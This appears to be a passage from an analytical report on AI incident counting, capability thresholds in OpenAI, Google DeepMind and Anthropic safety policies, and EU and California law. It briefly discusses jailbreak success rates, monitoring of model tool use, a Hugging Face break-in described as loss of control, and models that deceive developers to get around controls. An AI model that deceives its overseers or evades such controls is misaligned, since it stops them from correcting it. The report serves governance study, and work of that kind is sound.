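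### What incident records miss

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, is one of the main sources for counts of AI incidents. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. The entries come mostly from news stories, so the total depends on what journalists notice and choose to report. An entry may cover anything from a single fake video to a fraud with millions of plays.

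Many cyberattacks are never recorded in such a database, because victims have good reasons not to report them. Developers can search the records of their own services, as Anthropic did, but nobody keeps such records when an attacker runs a downloaded model on a private computer. Dream learned which AI tools the firewall attackers had used only because it obtained their files.

Early reports can also exaggerate. Two security companies withdrew claims about the PHP2Shell flaws within days. Sophos reported a successful attack, then said it had seen only failed attempts. Palo Alto Networks linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws, then could not confirm the link. Meanwhile, the real attacks on firewalls went unreported for most of a week. Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, notes that the extent of the exploitation remained unclear even after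 the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed it on 26 October.

Even a well-documented incident may have no clear cause. An analyst could count all of the $6.3 billion from Binance as AI-enabled harm, or none of it, depending on whether the attackers would have succeeded without the AI tool.

These problems make it difficult to test statistically whether capability scores predict incidents. A simple model would be

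expected incidents = *u* × e^(*a* + *bC*)

where *u* is the amount of use, *C* is a capability score, *a* sets the starting rate and *b* shows whether more capable models cause more incidents per use. Leaving out *u* can give a badly misleading answer. While recorded incidents rose by 56% in 2024, ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled, from about 100 million to 300 million. Incidents per user would then have fallen by almost half, even though models were improving. The database covers much more than ChatGPT, so this isn't evidence that AI became safer, but it shows how much the choice of denominator matters.

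Including *u* creates a different problem, because people use a model more when it is more capable, and holding use constant removes one of the ways capability leads to harm. Reporting habits and defences also change from year to year, and with only a few years of data, their effects are hard to separate from those of rising capability.

### When a warning prevents the harm

A warning can look false afterwards because people acted on it. In December, Irei was still asking whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The small number of break-ins doesn't show which it was, because people installed patches and took sites offline in response to the warning.

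A calculation shows how little the outcome reveals. Suppose an observer gives equal odds to two views. On the alarming view, the chance of mass break-ins was 30% if nobody acted. On the relaxed view, it was 1%. Suppose also that the response cut either chance to a fifth, so that they became 6% and 0.2%. After a quiet month, the probability that the alarming view was right is

(0.5 × 0.94) / (0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.998) ≈ 48.5%

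The observer began at 50% and has learned almost nothing. If nobody had acted, the same quiet month would have reduced the probability to about 41%.

This reasoning can excuse any failed prediction, because someone who warns of a disaster can always say that the warning prevented it. The claim therefore needs separate evidence, and the best would come from systems whose owners did nothing. If attackers broke into many unrepaired servers and few repaired ones, the repairs prevented break-ins. If they attacked neither, the threat was probably weaker than people thought, at least over that period.

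In the case of PHP2Shell, millions of sites remained unrepaired at the end of October, but attackers had still not compromised a WordPress site. This suggests that the difficulty of the attack protected the sites more than the repairs did. But Trail of Bits built an attack and kept it private, which suggests that the difficulty was temporary. The early repairs may have mattered mainly because they protected the largest hosts before anyone less careful could build an attack too.

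Forecasters could make such disputes easier to resolve by stating in advance how likely the harm is if people act on the warning and how likely it is if they don't. People could then check the first probability directly against events and estimate the second from systems whose owners ignored the warning.

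## How company policies and laws use capability thresholds

Many AI developers try to decide in advance how they will act on test results by writing down a level of ability at which they will strengthen their safeguards or stop development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that most of these policies set such levels for dangerous capabilities. Eight, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also gave conditions for halting development.

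### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt, such as the ability to help someone with a basic science degree make a chemical weapon. A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given size may be, such as a chance of at most one in 10,000 per year that a model contributes to an attack that kills 1,000 people.

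People ultimately care about risk, and a capability threshold ignores much of what risk depends on, such as how many people can use the model. Developers still mostly use capability thresholds because they can test whether a model gives correct instructions. They can only estimate whether the annual chance of harm is above, say, one in 10,000, using guesses about attackers, defences and damage that could each be badly wrong.

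A capability threshold nevertheless depends on a view about acceptable risk, which developers usually leave unstated. Suppose ten groups attempt a certain attack each year, and society will tolerate one success per decade. The model must then keep each group's chance of success below

0.1 / 10 = 1%

If the number of groups rises to 40, the limit falls to 0.25%. A developer that kept its original threshold would then be accepting four times as much risk.

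Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mixes the two kinds of threshold. A model reaches its critical level for cyberattacks if it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". That harm depends on attackers and defenders as well as the model, so a capability test alone can't establish that a model has reached the critical level.

Google DeepMind then makes a separate decision about risk. Staff first assess what the model could do without safeguards, then the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and finally whether that risk is acceptable. They consider how widely the company will release the model, how often similar misuse has occurred, and whether comparable models are already public. The framework sets no numerical limit, and the company acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis.

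### How OpenAI applied its threshold to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal.

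OpenAI used several substitutes for such attacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the benchmark built on known flaws in Chrome. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI made another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and found and exploited two previously unknown flaws during it.

The Critical level is about unknown flaws, so experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found new flaws in both. Its browser attack could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a web page file. Its other attack gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

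OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. This required some judgement, because the level's definition refers to "many" systems and the company's public account describes expert tests on one browser and one operating system. It is reasonable to expect the skill to carry over to other systems, but someone reading the definition strictly could have asked for more evidence.

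OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published 25 days earlier, explains that staff could no longer rule out the Critical level and that the company treated this as enough to trigger precautions. This rule creates a safety margin, but the margin has no fixed size. Google DeepMind instead sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn if a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment.

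Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped this number in 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its change log that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

OpenAI's precautions delayed its work and required more computing power. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model whenever it used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Part of this delay was a response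 to the Hugging Face incident, so the case doesn't show how much the threshold would have achieved by itself.

Before release, OpenAI also had to decide whether its safeguards against malicious users were good enough. In its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would still get past the refusals at least once with a probability of

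1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker would also have to get past filters and account checks. But a refusal rate doesn't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

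OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released Astra on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would also block some legitimate work by defenders. The decision therefore involved weighing one group's safety against another's, a judgment OpenAI couldn't make from the test results alone.

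### General capability and separate domains

All three companies set levels for separate dangerous abilities, but they use general capability differently.

| Company | Areas with their own levels | Role of general capability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | No separate threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research; stealth and awareness of its situation | Helps decide whether an updated model needs a full assessment |
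| Anthropic | Known and new kinds of chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned systems; automated research | The pace of general progress can trigger the threshold for automated research |

Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, unless that release is low-risk, such as one to a few trusted testers. For later versions, staff look at general benchmarks and other features, such as the model's size, to see whether its abilities have changed materially. This saves work, but a version with extra training in biology could gain a dangerous ability while its general scores barely moved. The company may also run short versions of its tests for particular dangers, which would help catch this.

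Anthropic's table of thresholds does not cover cyberattacks by users, the danger that led OpenAI to apply its strictest level. Yet Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its cyber abilities, so a company can act on a capability result without a threshold. When it does, outsiders have no written rule to check the decision against.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies only partly on capabilities in its argument about sabotage by misaligned systems. It first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then discusses their propensities and the company's monitoring.

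Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the closest of these to a limit on general capability, such as Pachocki's proposed limits on pretraining loss. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if the speed of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI, which is the trigger that METR's estimates left in doubt. For this second trigger, the earlier pace must have lasted at least three generations of models, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

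Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better methods each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, the combined gain in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9), rather than 18-fold.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared in a regulatory filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole. Acting on a forecast also makes sense when benchmarks reveal an acceleration only after it has happened. But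 outsiders can't check this forecast because the filing doesn't identify the future models or the expected acceleration.

Anthropic has also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the automated-research threshold, its own plans include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for threats. If it leaves important information out of a public risk report on models that cross this threshold, at least one outside reviewer must assess the full version.

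The recommendations for the industry are stricter. They include making a strong argument that even employees with the highest level of access couldn't use the models to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because it thinks the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones paused alone. It promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if it hasn't yet contained the risk but has strong evidence that all its close competitors have. Otherwise, crossing the threshold leads to more scrutiny but not necessarily a stop.

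### METR's proposal for models behind the frontier

General capability plays its largest role in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the best. These developers first run cheap public benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. If a model scores below a set limit on all of them, the developer may be able to skip expensive tests for dangerous abilities, such as trials with human participants. If it reaches the limit on any of them, the developer must run the full tests.

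A model can skip the full tests only if it meets three conditions. It must have a low general score, it must score well below experts and earlier leading models on inexpensive tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research, and its developer must not have specially trained it on chemical or biological data. The training data condition is meant to catch specialised biological tools like those that RAND rated "Red".

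METR leaves the limits in its template blank but gives scores for comparison. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and GPT-4o 57.4%. A developer following the template would therefore set its limit well below 57%.

The approach makes sense for abilities that closely follow general capability, as hacking seems to. It also spares small developers the cost of testing for abilities their models almost certainly lack. But the template's general limits are below the level of the best models of early 2024, and most new general-purpose models would now exceed them.

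Raising the limits as the best models improve would restore the exemption but weaken the reason for it. A model's similarity to an older one is reassuring if evaluators have tested the older one thoroughly and found no serious danger, but being a year behind the best models is much less reassuring once those models have dangerous abilities. METR's template has a better rule, which lets a developer argue that its model lacks an ability by comparing it with a model that has already been fully tested.

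### What the EU and California require

The main laws start with a screen that takes even less work to apply, the computing power used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

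The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it is one way for a company to show that it meets the Act's requirements. The table covers the Act and the safety part of the code together.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | State-of-the-art tests, including adversarial ones, normally with independent evaluators | Large developers must publish and follow their own method of assessing catastrophic risk |
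| Propensities | Part of the risk assessment | Large developers must address the risk that a model evades oversight during internal use |
| Deployment | Monitoring after release | A public report at release, and regular summaries of internal-use risk to the state |
| Incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
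| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Under the code, companies must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Effects on employment aren't among these compulsory risks. Companies define risk tiers by capabilities, may also use propensities or risk estimates, and must leave a safety margin. They must also look beyond capability to how people will use the model and what tools it will have.

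SB 53 requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to explain how they set and assess capability thresholds, but it doesn't set the thresholds. It covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It doesn't define how probable such an incident must be for the risk to qualify.

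The incident rules also have gaps. California requires a loss of control to be reported only if it causes death or injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face wouldn't qualify under that rule. It might qualify under a separate rule on models that deceive their developers to get around controls, if the deception also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less computing power than California's limit. Those models would fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model however capable they were, even if a larger model brought the company under the law. The EU's limit is a tenth of California's, and the European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including benchmark results and the number of users.

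GovAI notes that both laws build on company frameworks. OpenAI (2026) has since published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its existing practices fit the two laws. Basing the laws on company frameworks makes compliance easier and gives some legal force to promises that companies could once abandon freely. But a company that chose a weak or vague threshold may be able to keep it.

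### Vague levels and findings without a public response

Many thresholds are vague. One of Anthropic's refers to AI that can "significantly help" people make weapons, and one of Google DeepMind's to AI progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates. Two careful assessors could read the same results and disagree about whether a model had crossed either threshold. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine this. But a more precise rule tied to one benchmark may be out of date within months.

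Even with precise wording and further testing, people could also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose everyone agreed that releasing a model would create a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, and that the model would save 50 lives a year through better medicine. The expected loss from an attack is 10 lives a year, so someone who compares only expected deaths would release the model. Someone else might refuse because they think a catastrophe is worse than the same number of scattered deaths, or because the people at risk never agreed to the risk.

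Companies now make most of these choices themselves. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve when the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are already dangerous. Anthropic thinks that third parties should eventually judge such assessments for all leading developers.

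Outside evaluators already produce many findings, but there is little public evidence that companies act on them. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations had published since March 2023. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks.

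Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk, and the company gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 of those 179 (86%). A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a limit on access, that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Casper and colleagues also found that 40 of the 211 findings had some effect on government policy, but only one case involved binding action.

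The 86% would include any problem that a company fixed privately, or fixed publicly without crediting the evaluator, so it is not an estimate of how often companies ignored a risk. If companies had privately dealt with half of the 154 findings, 43% of the 179 would still have had no adequate response. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share, and outsiders who have to rely on these systems can't be much reassured by fixes that may not have happened.

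### The case for committing in advance

Karnofsky argues that people who disagree about timing can still commit in advance. His argument doesn't depend on precise wording, and the Astra case gives it some support. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, well before its models had such advanced cyber abilities. It announced its precautions the day after concluding from Astra's results that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. Without a written level, staff would have had to argue about whether the results mattered at all while holding back a valuable product.

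A company can still revise a threshold as it gets close to meeting it. Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold in April and July 2026, then declared in November that it had met the threshold. The July change excluded cases where AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been hard to define. This is plausible, and the changes don't look like an attempt to avoid the threshold, since Anthropic later declared it met.

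Critics could examine those revisions because Anthropic had published the old wording, the new wording and its reasons. California now similarly requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the developer doesn't need anyone's permission to make the change.
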